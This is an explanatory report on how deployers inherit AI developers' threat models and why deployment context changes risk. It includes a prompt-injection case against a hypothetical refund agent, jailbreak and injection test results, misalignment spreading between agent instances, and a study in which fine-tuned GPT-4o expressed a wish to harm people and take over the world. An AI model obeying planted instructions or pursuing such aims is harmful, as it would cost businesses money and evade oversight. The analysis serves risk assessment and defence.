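# Inherited threat models and deployment context in AI risk assessment

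## What is an inherited threat model?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many other organisations use those models to answer customers, summarise medical notes, screen job applications or write software. The developers publish documents about the harms they have considered and tested for, but they don't write them with a particular hospital or shop in mind. An organisation has an inherited threat model if it relies on these documents without checking that their assumptions hold for its own use.

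### Documents and roles

A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause which harm, by what route and under what assumptions. For example, a person with little training could use a public chatbot to plan the production of a pathogen. This threat model assumes, among other things, that the chatbot is open to strangers and that the person could not easily get the same help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes threat modelling as a process for finding vulnerabilities in a model or system and anticipating how it could cause harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three threat models that large developers have in common: that their products help someone build a biological weapon, that they help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that they automate AI research itself.

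A developer sets out how it plans to handle such harms in its frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. These policies spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. In them, developers usually promise to take specific safety or security measures if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model or product on its tests, risks and safeguards. Many people use the older name, model card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the labels overlap in practice, although strictly a model card describes a model and a system card describes a whole system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering.

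Most deployments involve four roles. The developer trains a general-purpose model and releases it. The integrator builds a product or agent on another company's model for others to use. The deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service, and the user is the person who interacts with it. One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT, and a bank that builds its own assistant on a purchased model is both integrator and deployer.

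Other sources define these roles differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses "deployer" both for firms that use AI internally and for firms that put it into products for customers, so the term covers most integrators. EU law calls the developer of a general-purpose model a "provider", but *Article 3* of the AI Act (European Commission text) also applies that term to those who develop an AI system, so an integrator can be a provider too. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" (Digital Policy Alert copy).

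### How a deployer inherits a threat model

The most visible form of inheritance is citation, in which a deployer that has to file a risk assessment attaches or summarises the developer's system card. Brundage and colleagues observe that people choosing an AI system typically rely on assessments by the company that made it and by third parties. This is reasonable for choosing between two models, but weaker for assessing the deployer's own use. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) argues that firms ask which model is safest, although they can learn little about their own configuration from a vendor's evaluation.

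A deployer may also be unable to check the assumptions behind the developer's claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 25% on the criterion for risk models. The developer mentions threat modelling for each of its risk domains but does not disclose the risk models, scenarios, experts or method. Some of this secrecy has a good reason, since developers withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models so that nobody can use them as a guide.

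Other deployers write nothing down because they believe that the developer has already done the work. The essay *The Factory Gate Fallacy* describes this belief as the idea that "safety is finished where the thing is made" and that everyone downstream merely calls an API (the interface through which one program uses another). The belief has some basis. A developer has expertise and access that a shop or a clinic lacks, and Brundage and colleagues note that a safety improvement in a model benefits many applications at once. But they still want separate assessments of deployments in high-risk settings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* goes further and argues that even well-executed model evaluations cannot by themselves prevent harm in context, and that the expertise to prevent it often lies outside the companies that develop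 models.

Inheritance is harder to spot when the deployer runs its own tests but takes its list of harms from the developer. Such a list can leave out risks that depend on how people use the system. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) examines a provider's risk assessment for an AI recruitment tool. The provider had put too much weight on properties of the model, such as its accuracy and fairness measurements. Its tests and risk management did not fully address automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Responsibility for that risk might in practice shift to the employer. An employer that copied the provider's list would measure accuracy and fairness again without observing how recruiters use the tool.

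### Why tests of the model cannot settle the matter

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the underlying problem into a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system. M is the model, meaning its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. S is the scaffold, everything built around the model: its instructions, its memory, its tools, its interface, and retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input. C is the setting: who the users are, what field the system works in and who oversees it. (Vishwarupe and colleagues use "deployment context" for C alone. Here the term covers S and C together, since a deployer has to assess both.)

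They illustrate the formula with two imaginary clinics that use the same model to support decisions about patients. Clinic A passes each question straight to the model and returns its first response. Clinic B uses a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. A doctor at each clinic asks about an interaction between two drugs. Clinic A's system answers the question as asked. Clinic B's system points out what information is missing and gives no recommendation until the doctor supplies it. The weights and the kind of work are the same, so the whole difference comes from S.

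Now suppose a rule g predicts deployed behaviour from T(M), the results of testing the model alone. Both clinics use the same M, so T(M) and the prediction g(T(M)) are the same for both. But f(M, S_A, C) and f(M, S_B, C) differ, so the prediction is wrong for at least one clinic. Longer or cleverer tests of M alone do not help, because they still lead to the same prediction for both clinics. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning that the available data are compatible with more than one value of it.

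Tests of M would be enough if every deployment had the same scaffold and setting, or if scaffold and setting didn't affect the behaviour in question. Vishwarupe and colleagues hold that neither is typically true, and they support this with an audit of benchmarks and a test on 180 transcripts. Their logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how large the differences are. For some behaviours, f may barely change when S and C do, and a developer's results would then carry over well, but this has to be checked separately for each risk.

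A developer can only test a model by giving it input through some interface, so a result in a system card measures f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ and C₀ are the scaffold and setting used in the developer's tests. A deployer can use the result to the extent that its own scaffold and setting resemble the developer's, or that the result stays stable when they change. To judge this, the deployer needs to know what the test conditions were.

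Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the practical objection that model tests are scalable, reproducible and comparable between laboratories, whereas every deployment is different, so a field that tested only deployments would struggle to make comparisons. They accept that comparability is important and keep model tests as a useful proxy with limited validity, but they object to inferring claims about a deployed system from such tests. Brundage and colleagues call the wider mistake "abstraction error", which means treating a partial unit of analysis, such as one component in isolation, as enough to judge the whole.

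### A test for deployment-specific risk

The AI Act and Bengio and colleagues both define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This definition suggests a practical test. An assessor can name a harm, hold the model fixed, change something in the scaffold or the setting, and see whether the probability or severity changes. If either does, the risk is deployment-specific, and nobody can estimate it without knowing the deployment context.

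In the clinic example, the scaffold changes. The harm might be a recommendation that is dangerous for a patient with an allergy the doctor forgot to mention, and it is more likely at clinic A. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give an example where the setting changes, with the same humanoid robot able to work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it comes close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply on contact. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a change in an AI model's deployment environment can significantly alter its risk profile even if its capabilities stay the same.

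Some risks depend little on the deployment. A thief might steal the weights from the developer's servers, but a clinic's scaffold doesn't affect the chance of that. The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon also changes little when one more business adopts it, if a would-be attacker can already use the same model through the developer's own chatbot. Deployers have good reason to leave the assessment of such risks to the developer. Almost any risk shifts a little if the deployment changes enough, so it is sensible to treat a risk as dependent on deployment only when the shift would alter what a careful deployer does.

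Deployment context can create a risk or increase an existing one. A system with no access to payments cannot pay the wrong person, so that risk exists only where someone has connected a payment tool. The tendency to state falsehoods comes with the model, but the context determines how often it matters and how much damage it does.

Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, build a similar separation into a catalogue of 41 security risks for systems that use retrieval. A security engineer describes a deployment by six properties:

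- the type of system
- who controls the documents that go into it
- how exposed it is to networks
- whether it remembers conversations
- where the model runs
- whether it can take actions

Fixed rules then remove impossible risks, mark others as more harmful or less likely, or add a new attack surface. Switching off conversation memory removes one risk, while moving the model to the cloud removes none and makes three confidentiality risks worse, because an outside company now processes the data. The worked example, a public shopping search engine that handles more than text, keeps 40 of the 41 risks. Under the same rules, a text-only system with no memory on an isolated network keeps 33. The method is better for sorting risks than for estimating their size, because the rules produce labels rather than probabilities and the catalogue has no attack aimed specifically at systems that take actions.

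### The refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer wants to answer customers faster, so it buys access to a frontier model through the developer's API and builds a support agent on it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, with limited human direction. This one reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The retailer is both integrator and deployer. The users are the customers who write in and the support staff who work alongside the agent.

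In its guidance on threat modelling for AI applications, Microsoft asks which external data a system takes in and under what trust assumptions, which tools it can invoke, whether it acts autonomously, and where human approval is required and how it is enforced. The retailer can answer all of these questions, but the developer can answer them only in general terms. API access lets a developer monitor usage and enforce some consistent settings, but the developer still has a narrow view of what customers do with the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

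| Part of the deployment | What the developer could know | What the developer could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | That support agents read messages from strangers, and how often the model follows planted instructions in the developer's own tests | What arrives in this inbox, and whether a guardrail (a separate filter on inputs or outputs) checks it first |
| Order records | That businesses connect models to databases | Which personal data the records hold, and whether the agent can open every customer's orders or only the sender's |
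| Refunds | How reliably the model uses tools in general tests | The largest refund the agent can issue, and whether the money can go to a new account |
| Oversight | How the model performs in tests with and without human approval | Which refunds the staff approve, and how closely they look on a busy day |
| Setting | Broad patterns of use across its customers | The retailer's refund policy, its usual level of fraud and the consumer law that binds it |

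Suppose a customer's email to a retailer's support agent contains a line telling the agent to refund an order that the customer never returned. If the agent treats the line as an instruction, that is a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an AI system wrongly takes for a command. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The developer can measure how susceptible the model is to such text, at least under its own test conditions. But the injection can lose the retailer money only because the retailer connected a refund tool, and the size of the loss depends on a limit that the retailer chose. A retailer that took its list of harms from the developer's common threat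 models would check whether its support agent gives advice on pathogens, but might never test how the agent handles a dishonest email.

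## What do developers' published assessments cover?

A frontier safety framework covers a few very large harms, and a system card covers a longer, more varied list. The retailer would find nothing about refunds in a framework. A system card does contain results relevant to refunds, but the developer obtained them under test conditions it chose.

### The harms that frameworks select

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. One concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend.

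| Threshold | When a model meets it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It could stand in for the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier for a well-funded team |
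| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |

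The threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how a model is used, since only models that people trust with a great deal meet it. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of concern, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The release included two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High for self-improvement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explains the Critical level for cybersecurity by saying that, with the right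 tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a deployer that buys from both companies inherits two different sets of thresholds.

Google's policy is the Frontier Safety Framework. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which surveyed its members' policies in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Every member's policy covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system that rapidly improves itself.

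The Frontier Model Forum also explains why the lists are so short. Frameworks suit risks with four features:

- The model adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, for instance tens of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- There is a credible route to that harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could come suddenly or be irreversible.

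A wrongly issued refund lacks at least two of these. It costs the retailer the price of an order, and the retailer can sometimes get the money back. The forum notes that many developers manage a broader range of risks through other policies, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. It's therefore reasonable for a developer to leave refunds out of its framework.

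Frameworks typically apply two kinds of threshold in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. A model that crosses it must then meet an acceptable deployment threshold, which applies to the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A High rating for biology therefore describes what a model could contribute without those safeguards. It doesn't mean that every product built on the model is dangerous, and the refund agent could still be unsafe if its model had a lower rating.

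A deployer that cites a framework also needs to give the version. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the first of these, version 3.0, changed the company's commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

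### What the results for GPT-6 Astra assume

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports results on health questions, false statements, teenage users and planted instructions, as well as the three tracked categories. Four of its tests show how much test conditions differ within one document.

| Test | What OpenAI tested | Attacker | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) | The model alone, without production safeguards such as classifiers | AI models that write hostile prompts, some of which adapt over several turns | The attacker |
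| Indirect prompt injection | An agent that reads content from outside parties | An automated attacker, GPT-Red, that plants instructions in this content | Someone with a legitimate request |
| Under-18s | The model with its protections for teenagers switched on | Some of the examples are adversarial | Someone whom OpenAI knows or believes to be under 18 |
| Simulated coding work | The model on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | None; the concern is the agent's own misbehaviour | OpenAI itself |

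The jailbreak test is harsher than real use in one respect, because OpenAI removed a layer of protection that its customers normally have. The attacks were also hard. Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the model is less likely to have simply learned to recognise them. In the multi-turn test, the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A deployer worried about users who want dangerous information can take some comfort from a good score.

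The injection test is more useful to the retailer. OpenAI reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell about eighteen-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. It reports 99.99% for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions of the company running the system. Which figure applies to the refund agent depends on how the retailer built it. An instruction planted in a customer's email is a direct attack if the agent receives the email as the user's message, but an indirect one if a member of staff asks the agent to work through an inbox, because the email is then outside content. Neither figure covers ordinary emails in which a customer lies about having posted the parcel.

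OpenAI ran the tests for teenagers with protections in place. Some are in the model, which OpenAI trained to apply stricter limits when information available to it suggests that the user is under 18. Others, such as break reminders and parental controls, are part of the ChatGPT service. A company that builds a homework tutor on the API would have to find out which protections come with the model and how the model would get information about a pupil's age.

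In the coding simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better at OpenAI's kind of coding work. It is weaker evidence about refunds, and comparing two models does not give the error rate in a different job. OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments, where it was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. These tests are closer to the retailer's case, though the retailer would still want to know what counted as unauthorised.

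OpenAI does some of the deployer's work by monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools, and by continuing to adjust its safeguards after release. But a monitor that looks for misalignment may not flag an agent that follows its instructions and refunds a dishonest customer. In a 9 September update to the section on alignment, OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Given the test conditions, the retailer still has to establish how emails enter the system, repeat the injection test with its own refund tool connected, and decide what the agent should do when a customer's story doesn't match the order record.

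### When the card describes a product

A developer knows more about deployment when it builds the product itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers an agent that could research a question in many steps, operate a remote web browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and reach a user's files through connectors to services such as Google Drive. It includes a section on product-specific risk mitigations. OpenAI said it added safeguards because the agent had a terminal and would reach more users than Operator, an earlier browsing agent. It also treated the launch as High for biology and chemistry, so the assessment covered the general threat model as well as the product's own.

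In the formula B = f(M, S, C), OpenAI had fixed M and nearly all of S before testing. A business that used ChatGPT agent without modifying it could rely on the test results much more than one that built its own agent on the same model. The first business would still have had to choose which files to connect and which staff could use the agent, since OpenAI could not know what was in a particular law firm's Google Drive.

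The distinction between the two kinds of card has since become less clear. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to that model's card. Readers of such a card therefore have to check whether each figure is for the bare model or for one of OpenAI's products.

### Outside ratings of the risk modelling

The most detailed rating of frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unattainable criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

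Anyone who inherits a developer's threat model also inherits some of these weaknesses. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a deployer can't tell whether its own tolerance is higher or lower. When developers don't publish their risk models, customers also can't compare the scenarios in them with their own circumstances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds more broadly that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly where a system's capabilities depend on its context and tools, and that most organisations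 do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The SaferAI scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, and the researchers warn that they show neither its quality nor what the company does in practice. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that specifies its threat models, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It also promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a section on threat modelling, with a part on biological and chemical threats. Both companies now publish more of their reasoning than the December rating might suggest, at least for the harms they have selected.

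Outside reviewers have also begun to check the conclusions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report and to other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had acknowledged in its policy's change log in February that ruling out an earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A hospital that quotes the published result should present it as a judgement, because specialists with privileged access can disagree about a threshold.

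### Misalignment that spreads after release

Developers usually test a model's tendencies before release and assume that they will hold afterwards. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, challenges this assumption in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026). Suppose a model behaves well in testing and almost always in use, but one instance adopts a harmful aim in some rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious task. That instance could leave traces in shared code, memory files or web pages, and other instances that read them might continue the behaviour. The model would not need to deceive its testers, because the problem would not yet exist when they tested it. Redwood's real example is xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly calling itself "MechaHitler" on X, which Redwood treats as a character trait that spread during deployment.

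Redwood Research compared how five developers dealt with this possibility. Only Anthropic discussed it explicitly, in its report on Claude Mythos. Redwood largely agreed with that analysis but noted that Anthropic's overall risk assessment never referred to it. Meta's report on Muse Spark gave an overall judgement about loss of control without mentioning spread. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had much relevant evidence, for example on monitoring, but no substantive analysis of the risk. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 also lacked a substantive analysis.

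Redwood considers serious spread of this kind quite unlikely at present, since current models plan poorly over long periods and are bad at staying hidden, but it is concerned that this will change as models improve. It considers the absence of such spread in earlier deployments weak evidence about the next one when each new model is more capable than the last. The comparison is now dated, because OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.5. The GPT-6 Astra card includes OpenAI's tests of unintended communication between agents, such as whether the model engages with messages from outside agents. Those tests cover one channel through which misalignment could spread. Whether a business's agents share memory or code depends on how the business has set them up.

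The one deployment that developers assess closely is their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm from internal use separately from harm through outside customers, and argues that the latter is less likely. It describes the safeguards in place: automated monitors that review activity after the fact, isolated environments, human or automated review of code changes, and classifiers that can block an action. OpenAI reports similar measures for Astra. It first restricted internal use, required the model to pass alignment tests before wider access, set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task, and paused work that didn't comply.

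These assessments are useful to deployers mainly as an example of method. A developer estimates the risk of a model in its own offices from what it knows about which systems the model can reach, who watches it and who can switch it off. The retailer knows the same things about its refund agent, so it can use the same method. It can't adopt Anthropic's conclusion, because Anthropic's monitoring does not cover the retailer's staff as they approve refunds.

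### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm is in the linked web page, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse must be outside the model, for example in the recipient's spam filter.

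O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, while other measures belong in the system or its setting. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that work on models isn't useless and accept that developers should train models to refuse some content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also write mostly about what one can learn from a model, whereas O'Keefe writes about where to make changes. A change to a model can reduce harm everywhere even if no test of the model can measure how much harm remains in any particular place.

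Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that information about biological weapons was already online and that the real obstacles were materials, laboratory skill and dissemination. Most questions from someone building a weapon would concern ordinary biology, so a model could be certain of not helping only if it refused all bioengineering questions. They criticised an early OpenAI study for measuring little beyond access to information. Developers have since moved towards assessing the later steps. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as learning about it. The GPT-6.2 card, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes an exploratory test of how much laboratory work the model could carry out alone. That test took place in simulation with three harmless organisms, so it leaves out much of the practical difficulty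 Narayanan and Kapoor described.

For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. An early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that also refused every request in the test. OpenAI improved the model's own refusals without knowing anything about its future customers, which supports O'Keefe. The earlier results also support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the danger of the same underlying model depended on the safeguards around it.

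OpenAI's control of both layers matters more for dividing the work. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can test the refusals and the classifiers together, which gives the retailer another reason to leave this assessment to the developer. A biotechnology company may not be able to leave it to the developer, because Anthropic allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users, and a company with an exemption no longer has the safeguards on which the general result depends. The company's own checks on staff and laboratory orders then become part of the assessment.

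The refund is closer to the phishing email, because a request to refund a returned order reads the same whether or not the parcel came back. The warehouse's records show whether it did. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection than to misuse. O'Keefe has a point here, because any shop will lose less money using a model that better resists planted instructions.

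How much less a retailer would lose with the better model depends on the retailer's own setup, such as its refund limit. Suppose it receives 1,000 emails with planted instructions, each as hard to resist as the average indirect attack in OpenAI's test, and its agent can refund up to $50 at a time. At the older attack success rate of 3.77%, about 38 emails would work and the retailer could lose about $1,900. At 0.21%, about two would work and it could lose about $105. If the refund limit were $5,000, the retailer could still lose about $10,500 with the better model.

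## What risks come from the data a model is given?

A deployer can give a model its own data in two ways. Retrieval adds documents to the model's input, which changes only the scaffold (S in the formula B = f(M, S, C)). Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the deployer's examples, which changes the weights (M). The retailer might connect the refund agent to its returns policy and product manuals, and also fine-tune the model on old conversations so that it writes like the shop's staff. Either step can change how often the model refuses dangerous requests, a behavior that developers test at length before release.

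### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can make a model less safe, even though the deployer chooses the documents it answers from. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found this effect in most of the eleven models it tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. Each model answered 5,592 harmful questions twice, once from its own knowledge and once with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched the question, when it was told to use only those paragraphs. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

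Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when given retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

Dangerous paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Wikipedia supplied a harmful answer for just 5.3% of the questions, and several models became less safe even when all five paragraphs were harmless:

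| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents were much more dangerous than safe ones, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, safe documents account for 0.947 × 7.9%, or about 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points.

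An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used a passage about police putting GPS trackers on vehicles to give advice on evading pursuit. At other times it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added dangerous knowledge of its own. They suspect that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse bare questions, and that a request to summarise sources is different enough to avoid triggering a refusal, but they did not test this directly.

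Gemma-7B seems to be an exception only because it was bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answers. A deployer that counted only refusals would have mistaken this poor performance for caution.

A developer's results can also overstate the risk of jailbreaks in a system with retrieval. An and colleagues used an automated method to find jailbreaks that worked on Llama-3-8B without retrieval, and most of them failed once the model had documents to read. A developer's jailbreak score may therefore be too high or too low for a system with retrieval.

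The 2025 experiment did not control what the search found. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) removed the search and gave documents directly to five open models. They asked each model 346 harmful questions under four conditions, after checking that the documents "on the topic" contained no part of the answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

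| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A correct answer can still be safe, so three other models rated safety separately. They rated fewer answers unsafe than a reader might infer from the table, but every model was still least safe with a document that contained the answer. With documents that were merely on the topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were originally, or safer. Phi became slightly less safe, though its rate of unsafe answers stayed very low. Only Qwen became clearly less safe, and in one case it wrote that the documents lacked the information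 and then supplied it from memory. Answers were safest with unrelated documents, so extra text alone can't be what made the models less safe.

These results confirm that a refusal rate measured without documents does not apply to a system with retrieval. They weaken the more surprising claim that harmless documents often make a safe model unsafe, since this happened clearly in only one of five models. Method may explain part of the difference in results. An and colleagues counted documents as unsafe only if two judge models agreed, so some of their "safe" sets may have contained part of an answer.

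All the models in the 2025 experiment date from 2023 and 2024. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested newer models, but only small ones, and left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the terms of service. Neither experiment shows how often a current frontier model would fail in this way. Saravanan and Fraser also left out privacy, because Wikipedia is public, and specialised advice, because what counts as harmful there depends heavily on context. Both omissions matter to companies that connect models to private records.

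The retailer should check what its documents contain. A returns policy won't help a model answer dangerous questions. But if the shop sells cleaning products and connects their safety data sheets, some of those sheets will state which products are hazardous together, so the retailer should test the model again on a set of harmful questions with the sheets connected. Retrieved text can also contain a prompt injection, and a firm's records can influence what an unsupervised agent does, but those risks depend more on the agent's tools and autonomy.

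### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning raises a more basic problem for inherited threat models, because the developer tested a model with different weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, drawn from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5.

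After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly did somewhat less damage. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better. Refusals weakened more consistently in some categories, including fraud and deception, than in others.

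Both models are long out of date, but the effect has also appeared in somewhat newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics problems, though a smaller one than after training on harmful material. *DataShield* (2026) suggests that this happens because the tuned model, though still able to recognise a harmful request, complies more readily with requests in general. If that is right, the retailer has some reason to worry about its old conversations. Support staff agree to most of what customers ask, so a model trained on their replies would have few refusals to learn from.

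### Fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow task leads to bad behaviour on unrelated ones. The misalignment rate depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that the team had picked out afterwards, and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

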